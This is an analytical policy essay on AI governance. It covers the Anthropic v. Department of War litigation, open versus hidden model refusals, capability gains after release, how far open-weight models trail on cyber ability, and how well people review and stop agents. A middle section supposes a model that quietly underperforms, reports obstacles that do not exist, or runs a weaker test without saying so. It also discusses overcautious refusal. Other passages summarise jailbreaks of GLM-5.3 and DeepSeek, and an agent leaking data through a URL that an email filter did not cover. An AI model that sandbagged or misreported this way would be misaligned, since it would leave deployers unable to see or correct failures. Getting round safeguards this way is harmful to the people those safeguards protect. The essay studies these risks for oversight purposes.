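On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the same three judges had refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that they had weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in the military's choice of AI during a war.

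The 2018 law is worded more broadly than § 3252. It covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny or disrupt its function. Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, thought this described what Anthropic does. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent tasks it objects to, and these had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested. The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions, but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion.

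Anthropic answered that it had no back door or remote off switch. The majority replied that the company did not need one, because it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Even a customer with full control over its copy of today's model will eventually need a replacement, and the developer will decide what that replacement is inclined to do.

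This describes the technology correctly, and it exposes a weakness in the idea that authority over a model passes to the customer on delivery. If Anthropic had deleted both prohibitions from the contract, Claude could still have refused the same tasks. Government lawyers in California made the same point, arguing that Anthropic might alter a model in advance regardless of what the contract allowed.

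But the point applies to every developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. It also matters less if the customer can test a new version and reject it, which is the arrangement Judge Lin described. The developer can still withhold a better model, but the customer can refuse a worse one unless testing misses the change.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the statute as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, because the words around it include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On this reading, Congress did not mean the statute to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

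The text gives some support to both readings. The majority can point out that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had earlier written "an adversary". The dissent can point out that the majority's broad reading of "manipulate" would cover almost any design decision that stops a product from doing something. A company that sells the military a drone with a maximum altitude has also limited the drone's function, and it would be odd to call that a national security risk. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own statements point to a different sort of threat.

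| | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from the 2018 act |
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| When Anthropic should have had a chance to respond | Before the measures | Afterwards was soon enough |
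| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion stands |

The two results are formally consistent because the statutes differ, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the courts disagree about motive, which affects other companies more than the definitions do. If the government punished criticism, a developer can avoid trouble by keeping quiet about its limits, but if the government acted on the refusal, a developer can get into trouble for the limits themselves.

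### What the courts left open

Neither court ordered Anthropic to drop its limits or the department to accept them. The courts did not have to determine whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets, or whether the law allows the kinds of surveillance that worried Anthropic. They also did not settle whether the government could use the Defense Production Act to force a developer to supply an unrestricted model, because Hegseth never carried out his threat to do so.

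The litigation was about how far the government may go once a developer has refused. An ordinary customer that dislikes a usage policy switches to another supplier. Under the 2018 law, the department can also bar its contractors from using the developer on department work. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures, most of which Judge Lin struck down, could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. A smaller developer might give up its limits to avoid even part of that loss. The CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by a computer and communications trade association, criticises the September ruling for creating uncertainty for government contractors in general.

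On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the original panel or the full D.C. Circuit. Its lawyers wrote that the majority's reading gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defence secretary, supported the request, as did other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians.

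The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. Until the court acts, the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force.

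### Who should set the limits

The government has a good case that does not depend on how it treated Anthropic. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a military budget, but neither can remove a company's board. Armed forces also need to know before an operation whether their tools will work. If each supplier wrote its own list of acceptable operations, the rules of war would depend on whose software the military used. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute objects to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer, who filed a brief on the government's side in the D.C. case, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

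The general argument for giving deployers authority applies here too. The department knows the facts of an operation and has to answer for the result. An AI company that hears about an operation from a contractor, as Anthropic apparently did, will know only a fraction of those facts.

Anthropic's best argument is that it set two general limits in advance and did not try to run operations. It told the department about the limits and offered to help it move to another supplier if it found them unacceptable. A manufacturer that knows its product fails under certain conditions may reasonably refuse to sell it for use in those conditions. The case for leaving actions to the deployer is also weakest when those actions could harm strangers. Mass surveillance puts citizens at risk, and they may never learn that an agency used AI on them, so they can't hold the deployer to account as a bank's client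 can.

This defence works better for the limit on weapons than for the one on surveillance. When a limit rests on reliability, both sides can check how reliable the model is, and the developer should lift the limit once tests show that the model is good enough. Testing Claude can't settle whether the law protects privacy well enough, and Anthropic has no public mandate to settle that question.

There is a good case for having legislatures set such limits rather than contracts. A contract binds only the parties to it. Hegseth said that other suppliers had not raised Anthropic's concerns, so the two prohibitions could keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, but the military could still use another supplier's AI in them. A statute would cover every supplier and every agency, and legislators would have to defend it in public. Courts could also enforce it, whereas Anthropic could not see whether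 the military was keeping its promise.

Legislation would also fit the department's demand for a clause allowing all lawful uses, because such a clause excludes whatever Congress makes unlawful. If Congress banned mass surveillance of Americans with AI, the department could have its clause, Anthropic could drop its prohibition, and the limit would remain in law. Anthropic's argument that existing law has fallen behind the technology is an argument for legislation.

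Congress may take years to pass a statute, or may decide not to, and in the meantime officials can interpret old laws broadly. A developer that sells without limits while it waits may see its model used in the way it feared. Contractual limits therefore make sense as a stopgap, provided they are few, published and general, and the customer can leave without penalty. The real-time exception Michael described fails this test. If an operation is important enough to need an exception, a court or a senior official should grant it, since neither sells the product.

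### Open refusals and hidden ones

Everyone in the Pentagon dispute knew what the two limits were. But the government also worried about undisclosed guardrails built into Anthropic's products, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no concrete reason to suspect Anthropic of sabotage, but also noted that models can respond in ways that diverge from their trainers' goals. A model might therefore hold back effort even if no one at the developer planned it.

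Suppose a customer gives a model difficult coding tasks for a lawful purpose that conflicts with the principles the model learned in training. The model doesn't refuse, but it abandons working solutions or reports obstacles that don't exist, and it completes 10% of the items the customer grades. It completes 16% on equally hard tasks whose purpose raises no such conflict.

The customer would have little chance of noticing. This model fails 84% of the items even when it does the work properly, so any single failure looks normal. By a standard calculation, the customer would need to grade roughly 490 items under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It would need more if items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The customer would also have to suspect that the stated purpose of the work matters, because tests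 that never vary it would show no gap.

If models can behave like this, one of Judge Lin's reasons is weaker than it looks, though the ruling doesn't depend on it. The department tests Claude with prompts that resemble real military work, which should reveal a model that refuses such work but might not reveal one that does it slightly badly. The same doubt would apply to any other supplier's models, including OpenAI's, so it is no reason to single out Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the time that the department broke with Anthropic.

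An open refusal leaves the deployer in charge of what happens next. If an agent refuses a hospital's request to test the hospital's own network, the security team can apply to the developer for clearance, use another model, hire a human tester or report the refusal as a mistake. If the agent instead has doubts and runs a weaker test without saying so, the team receives a report of three minor flaws and believes that the network is otherwise sound. The hospital still formally makes every decision, but its patients' records remain exposed because it does not know that it needs to arrange another test.

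The controls described earlier offer little protection against this. An approval gate can hold back an action that an agent proposes, but it cannot catch something the agent leaves out. A log would show that the test ran and finished. The hospital would then have to answer for a failure that it could not see or prevent.

Open refusals also have drawbacks. A refusal in the middle of a cyberattack may do more damage than mediocre help, and a developer that trains its models to refuse too readily takes decisions away from its customers, even if the models explain their refusals politely. A model should therefore raise its objection before it starts the work whenever it can, so that the deployer has time to make other arrangements. Buyers such as hospitals and defence ministries could also use their contracts to require the developer to disclose the categories of work that a model has been trained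 to refuse, test whether the model's performance drops when the purpose of a task changes, and share the results for each new version before the customer installs it.

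## Whether control at release still holds once a model is in use

Wang's rule gives developers authority over dangerous capabilities because they usually see the evidence first. This works only if the abilities developers test before release roughly match the abilities people will have afterwards. Today, using a model doesn't normally change its trained parameters, but its abilities also depend on the computing power, software and data that other people add.

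### How a model gains abilities after testing

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call these improvements "non-model gains". The simplest comes from extra computation at run time. A user can let a model work on a problem for longer, or have it produce many answers and combine them. In 2025 researchers used one such technique to make Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2, another open-weight model, beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes.

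Better scaffolds also make a model more capable. Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and in 2024 it became the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about. A good scaffold takes skill to design but costs far less than training a model, and anyone can copy the design once it is public. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and used it for espionage.

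Some customers also have data or equipment that a developer could not use in its tests, such as a government's list of undisclosed software flaws or its research on dangerous pathogens. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as using a thousand times more computation in training would have. They admit it is very hard to estimate how much secret material would add, and few organisations have any.

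None of these figures measures a dangerous ability. A small model that catches up on ordinary benchmarks hasn't necessarily caught up at designing pathogens. Goemans and colleagues also concede that many of the best-known scaffolds used models at or near the frontier, so the underlying model still limits what a scaffold can achieve. But they argue that as what models can do on a small budget improves, more people can do dangerous things, even if the most advanced abilities stay the same. They therefore want developers to ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, which is more useful than asking what the model can do at its best. For example, a test might represent a criminal group with $100,000 and two months.

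For everyday actions, the choice of tools probably matters more. McCann (2026) points out in *The Two Boundaries* that an agent's possible actions multiply with every tool it receives. A bank's agent with five tools can use them in about 9.8 million different sequences over ten steps (5¹⁰), and a sixth tool raises this to about 60 million (6¹⁰). Most of these are harmless or pointless, but nobody can test them all. In McCann's example, a company screens its agent's outgoing emails for sensitive information. The agent sends out the result of a database query by putting it in a web address and opening that address in its browser, which the filter doesn't cover. The model's developer could hardly have caught this before release, because it didn't choose the tools or the filter.

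Goemans and colleagues suggest that some system builders take on work that now falls mainly on developers. They see little point in burdening the makers of most products built on a model, such as language-learning apps, because these products don't make the model more dangerous. But a firm that sells a coding assistant or general-purpose agent significantly more capable than the underlying model could run its own evaluations and add its own safeguards. Goemans and colleagues think this matters most in coding, AI research and cybersecurity. Developers would still test their models with standard scaffolds and tell system builders what those tests could and couldn't show.

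This would help fill the gap that Wang's rule leaves between developer and deployer. It would also shift some work away from developers, and most of the people proposing it are employed by one, Google DeepMind. A practical difficulty is that a system builder would have to evaluate its product to find out whether it needed to evaluate it. A short screening test for every product in the three sensitive areas would avoid this. But the duty would not have covered the espionage group, which built a scaffold for its own use.

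### Open weights and fine-tuning

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up its filters, its monitoring and its power to close accounts. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the loss is permanent, because people can share copies and run them on private systems that nobody monitors. The developer can still write terms of use, but it has no practical way to detect most breaches and cannot withdraw access.

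Users can also change the model through fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters so that it writes in the same style. Someone else can use the same method to make a model stop refusing harmful requests. If customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers, the developer can inspect the examples and test the result. It can't do either with a downloaded copy, and AISI notes that people with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal without fine-tuning, by asking a few more times.

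In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of its open-weight model GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It then published them under the MIT licence, which places almost no conditions on use. The reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai had also added systems to screen risky requests and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people used the model once the weights were public.

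Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past Z.ai's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with safeguards. The team published these results for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI had found much the same weakness in earlier open-weight models.

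A hospital that runs GLM-5.3 on its own computers has a model that nobody else can alter or withdraw. This can be an advantage. Axios reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, needed to investigate a breach that involved OpenAI's models. Guardrails prevented leading American models from helping, so it used the earlier GLM-5.2. The hospital whose agent refuses to analyse an intruder's software is in a similar position. But a hospital that runs its own model has no developer screening its requests or noticing attacks on other customers, so its own controls are the only ones left, and a criminal group running the same model would face none.

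Companies that rent out computing power could provide another layer of control, because a model with 320 billion parameters, like GLM-5.3, needs far more memory than an ordinary computer has. Goemans and colleagues discuss having cloud companies verify their customers, screen some content or look for unusual bursts of computation. They also warn of serious legal, commercial and technical obstacles, including privacy. Someone who owns enough hardware could avoid these checks.

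### How many months a gate buys

Control at release protects the public only until a comparable model is available without safeguards, so how long that protection lasts depends on how far open-weight models trail the leading closed ones. Researchers usually estimate this lag by finding the closed model that a new open-weight model matches, then counting the time between the two releases.

AISI did so with 70 short hacking tasks and a set of simulated network attacks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its own results in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of cyber ability from the research group Epoch AI, which also has an index of general ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used another general index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

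| Estimate | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | The best since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | General | 64 days |
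| Raschka | Amazon Ergo (American) | General | 175 days |

The cyber gap seems to have narrowed, because AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But the estimates depend heavily on the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, so the shorter estimates may understate the lag. Raschka adds that developers of closed models may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

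The models differ more on long attacks than on short tasks. One AISI simulation, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and the leading American models step 28.5. The later steps are harder, so these numbers understate the gap. The simulated network also has no staff defending it, so it is easier to attack than a well-defended company. The British and American testers still judged Kimi K3 able to attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once someone had given it a way in. Many small businesses probably fit that description.

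It is less clear when an open-weight model caught up with Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic restricted in April. Fasano and colleagues say that similarly capable models "have now arrived", which would mean that the restriction gained less than five months, because GLM-5.3 came out in August. But Barry's estimate, counted back from August, puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) also reports that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was the firm's best result for an openly available model, but it was behind those of the leading models. GLM-5.3 probably has some, but not all, of the capabilities that made Mythos Preview alarming.

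Attackers may not need to match the best model if they can run a weaker one many times. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus run costs as much as 71 DeepSeek runs. If each DeepSeek run had an independent 5% chance of succeeding, at least one of the 71 would succeed 97% of the time (1 − 0.95⁷¹). But repetition doesn't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

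A gate on a cyber ability therefore seems to delay wider access by roughly four to seven months, perhaps longer for the most difficult attacks and less for attacks that become possible when attempts are easy to repeat. The cyber estimates do not apply to biology, and AISI warns against using its tests to draw conclusions about other abilities.

### Hardening the targets instead

If control at release holds for only about half a year, governments might do better to strengthen the likely targets of attack. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor laid the groundwork for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They see AI as a tool like electricity or the internet, which can transform society and still remain under people's control without drastic policies. In a later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary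 Government Intervention?*, they call restricting models "nonproliferation" and consider it brittle "because it relies on a single chokepoint". A single stolen model or open release by a rival can defeat the restrictions everywhere at once.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which spreads defences across society. A hospital could install updates faster and keep backups that an intruder can't reach, and a bank could confirm large payments by telephone. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI, and they don't require anyone to judge whether a model is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments neglect such measures because they depend on slow, ordinary policymaking, while intervening in a few AI companies is easier to justify. They warn that governments that keep putting off this work may be forced into restrictions that are more burdensome and less effective.

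Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute makes a related point about Hurricane Katrina. After the levee broke, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system. But hollowed-out public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths, and the new system did not fix either problem. Similarly, controlling the release of AI models does not fix a hospital's lack of working backups.

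Amodei warns that biology is the harder case, but some measures exist. Goemans and colleagues mention an American requirement that federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen their orders. This would make it harder to build a pathogen, no matter which model helped design it. But it also relies on a chokepoint, because a supplier that doesn't screen could undo much of the benefit.

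Supporters of gating reply that a temporary restriction gives defenders time to prepare. AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers have anything similar. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges organisations to patch their flaws and set up AI-enabled monitoring while they still can. Sceptics can accept this. A commentary excerpted in OODA Loop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* says that controls on access "can only ever be a temporary solution", which does not rule out using them to give defenders more time. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether defenders use that time.

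### What defenders did with the time

The restriction on Mythos Preview gives some evidence. Just Security reports that Anthropic gave access to 11 founding partners and 40 other organisations, along with $100 million in usage credits. Fasano and colleagues say that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but a discovered flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities and then fixed them, so attackers can never use them against an up-to-date browser, as Schneier (2026) points out in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*.

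Firefox was still vulnerable months later. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the "patch gap", the time between Mozilla publishing a fix in its code and users receiving the updated browser. They gave the model only information that was public when each version came out. The model used the upcoming fixes to work out what was wrong with the current version, then built a web page that stole a file from the computer of anyone who opened it.

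GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Preparing the experiment cost much more, bringing the total spent on Firefox to more than $100,000. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about the same spending. No hosting company's safeguards stopped the attacks on either browser, although the researchers had described the task as a security exercise. This weakens the case for cloud companies as the remaining layer of control.

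The experiment also shows a drawback of finding flaws quickly. Attackers can use each published fix to work out where the flaw is, so a programme that produces thousands of fixes gives them thousands of places to look. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and then shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome already issue updates weekly, which may still be too slow when an attack takes less than two days to build. The attacks on the latest versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. The work with Mythos had therefore left at least one flaw for an open-weight model to find.

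Saxe objects in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the restriction hurt defenders, because attackers got an open-weight model close to the frontier while most defenders could not use Mythos, the best model. Hugging Face's experience with guardrails gives this some support. But if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone without safeguards, attackers would also have had it in April. The objection best supports giving more defenders access sooner.

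Wider access may not be enough, because defenders may have to pay for much more computation than attackers do. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report on AI and cyber conflict, warns that defenders may be unable to afford the best AI for all their systems, while attackers can still afford to target one part. If checking a program costs about $1,000, as attacking one did in the Firefox experiment, a hospital with 300 programs would need $300,000 to check them all, while an attacker could start with $1,000.

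Hospitals depend on their software suppliers to do most of this checking. If a hospital takes nine months to install a repair, a restriction on release that holds for only six months will fail before the hospital benefits. The restriction on Mythos Preview probably helped large software companies a good deal, but it helped their customers only as quickly as those customers installed updates. The restriction seems to have been worthwhile, but its value came from the repairs, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of where the effort should go.

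### Measurements that would settle the matter

The most important missing figure is the gap between a model's test score before release and the score that the best systems built on it can reach later. Goemans and colleagues call for researchers to measure and forecast this gap. Control at release is reliable only if the model's score, plus any later gain from computation, scaffolds and data, stays below the threshold for a dangerous ability. Suppose the threshold is 60 and a model scores 45. If the typical later gain is 5 points, the model is safe to release, but if it is 20, a model that passed the test could later reach 65 and be dangerous.

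AISI or CAISI could estimate the gain by retesting models released a year ago with the best scaffolds now available. The tests would have to be private and report results for several token budgets. AISI has already checked its comparisons with a limit of 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million. Open-weight models still matched the same closed models, so its estimate of the lag doesn't seem to depend on the budget. But a developer setting a threshold also needs to know how much each model's own score rose.

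Estimates of the lag would be more useful if they started when a developer first saw an ability internally. A developer that tests a model privately for three months may use up much of the warning time before any defender hears about it. AISI also says its results can't predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps made by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so it would have to repeat the measurement for those.

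Somebody should then compare the lag with the time from the discovery of a flaw to the day an ordinary organisation, such as a typical hospital, has installed the repair. A six-month gate is valuable if that takes two months, but if it takes a year, money spent on faster updates would probably do more good than a slightly longer gate. Records of real attacks would also help, if investigators could establish which model the attackers had used. Frequent misuse of hosted models would be a reason to improve developers' safeguards, while a shift to downloaded models would mean that those safeguards were protecting fewer people.

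## Whether deployers can use the authority they are given

If controls on release last only some months, more depends on the organisations that deploy AI. Wang would give them the final say over each action, but a bank can still approve a wrong transfer by mistake, even though it would suffer from the error. To use its authority well, the bank needs enough information to recognise a bad action, enough attention to notice one, and the power to stop it in time.

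### What developers and system builders disclose

A bank first needs to know how its model tends to fail. The transparency index that fell from 58 to 40 in 2025 is the fullest measure of what developers publish. That edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 developers on 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover how the developer made the model, such as where the training data came from. Another 30 cover the model itself, including risk tests and a change log, and 36 cover its use after release. Developers earn points for disclosure, so one that published alarming test results would score as well as one that published good ones.

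Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new indicators, kept only 9 unchanged, and stopped giving points for some vague descriptions. In 2024, 14 companies wrote their own reports for the index. In 2025 only 7 did, and the researchers searched public sources for the other 6. The 18-point drop therefore doesn't measure how much less companies now disclose. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, had published the computing power and energy it used in training but no longer did in 2025.

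The average also matters less to a bank than which points the developers lost. They earned 27% of the available points on how they made their models, 46% on the models themselves and 49% on use after release. A bank deciding what its agent may send needs test results and change notices more than figures on the water used in training. However, companies often explained little about their testing methods, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. A high test score may partly reflect questions the model had already seen.

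IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses, averaged 78 points, so developers clearly can disclose much more. But most AI agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which are all in a middle group that averaged 36 points.

Even a full report on a model leaves out much of what an agent will do with its tools and memory. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, such as guardrails, test results and known incidents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%). For business agents, the share was 66%. Only four of the 30 agents had a published safety report on the agent itself rather than just its underlying model.

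These figures cover only public documents. A large bank can ask a supplier for more under a confidentiality agreement, but it's uncertain what the bank would get. HubSpot, a business software company, says that an outside firm tried to break into its Breeze agents, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. HubSpot also holds data security and privacy certificates, which may reassure the bank about how HubSpot stores the bank's data but don't show how often an agent picks the wrong recipient. Customers can't inspect the underlying model and may use the agents in ways HubSpot can't foresee.

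The approver also needs to see what the agent is doing in each case. Ten of the 30 products showed a detailed record of the agent's actions and reasoning, and six showed only a summary of its reasoning. For many of the business products, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public documents whether customers could monitor individual runs.

### How well people review what agents do

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude submitted for approval, which suggests that they push back when the question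 seems worth their time, though some of those rejections were probably about software design and not about danger. But many users had stopped answering the requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips them.

Anthropic then tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A separate AI system that judges each action before it happens blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

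Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product, which now uses the automated check by default. The testers also worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. A bank employee responsible for a client's file might check more carefully, and paid testers may get bored sooner than people doing their own work. I would not apply the 13.6% figure to a bank, but a reviewer there who faces dozens of similar requests could well show the same decline.

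The same data show that a tired reviewer adds little to a good automated check. The check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those, so using both would have cut the misses to 110.

The best evidence on review over a longer period comes from software companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review. The monthly average per developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total output roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

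| Share of proposed changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of changes also grew, so the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. But the share of changes that reversed an earlier one (reverts) did not rise.

He and colleagues read the flat revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. But it doesn't show that review remained good, because a revert happens only if somebody notices a fault and undoes the change instead of repairing it. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than changes in general, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.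 Neither reverts nor bug fixes would reveal faults that surface slowly, such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain.

The automated reviewers may have caught the problems that human reviewers used to catch, or the human reviewers may never have caught many. About half of changes received a human approval without comment, both before and after. Either way, the result is a poor guide to handling a bank's client files, because a company can undo a change to its code but not the disclosure of a client's file.

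Human review seems to decline most when one person runs many agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of changes without detectable AI use were formally reviewed by a second person. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. For people operating fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. The same group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, so their work was already reviewed less often than other people's.

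Reviewers also use AI to decide what to focus on. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers had used it to understand a change or guide their review, and 25% had used it to choose which parts to concentrate on. This probably helps them cope with the volume, but if the tool misses a dangerous part of the change, the reviewer may never look at it.

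### Whether anyone can stop the agent

Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n had no documented way, although they could act on their own. On some business platforms, a customer can only stop all its agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A bank with one faulty agent among hundreds would then have to halt the work of the others too, and its staff might wait too long to do it.

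In a survey of 2,000 senior technology executives by IBM (2026), two-thirds said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. IBM conducted the survey with Oxford Economics in 19 industries between January and April, and reported the results on 8 June. Some 70% of respondents said that teams in their organisations deployed technology faster than the IT department could track it, and an organisation cannot stop an agent it does not know about. The organisations had an average of 54 incidents with agents in the past year, and about nine of these (17%) took more than four hours to contain.

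IBM sells AI, cloud services and consulting, so it gains if executives worry about control and buy help. The survey's wording also makes agreement easy, because hardly any company that rents software from another fully controls it. The survey defined an "incident" as anything unintended or harmful that a person had to correct, which could include trivial mistakes. It therefore shows that the worry is common, but not how often someone tried to stop an agent and failed.

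IBM also reports that organisations with controls built into their AI systems had 25% fewer incidents. The IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) warns that such comparisons do not prove that the controls caused the difference. Companies able to build these controls are probably better run in other ways too.

A second survey by IBM (2026), published on 17 June, found that most organisations were locked into AI systems they could not easily change. A bank in this position can still switch an agent off, but the decision is harder because the agent's work may have to wait until staff can take it over or the bank can find another supplier.

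### What would help

Nobody could review everything that a large company's agents do. The organisations in IBM's first survey expected to run an average of 1,661 agents by 2027. If every agent made 100 decisions a day and a person spent 30 seconds reviewing each one, the reviews would take about 170 people working full time. If only 1% of the decisions went to a person, about 17 people could spend five minutes on each.

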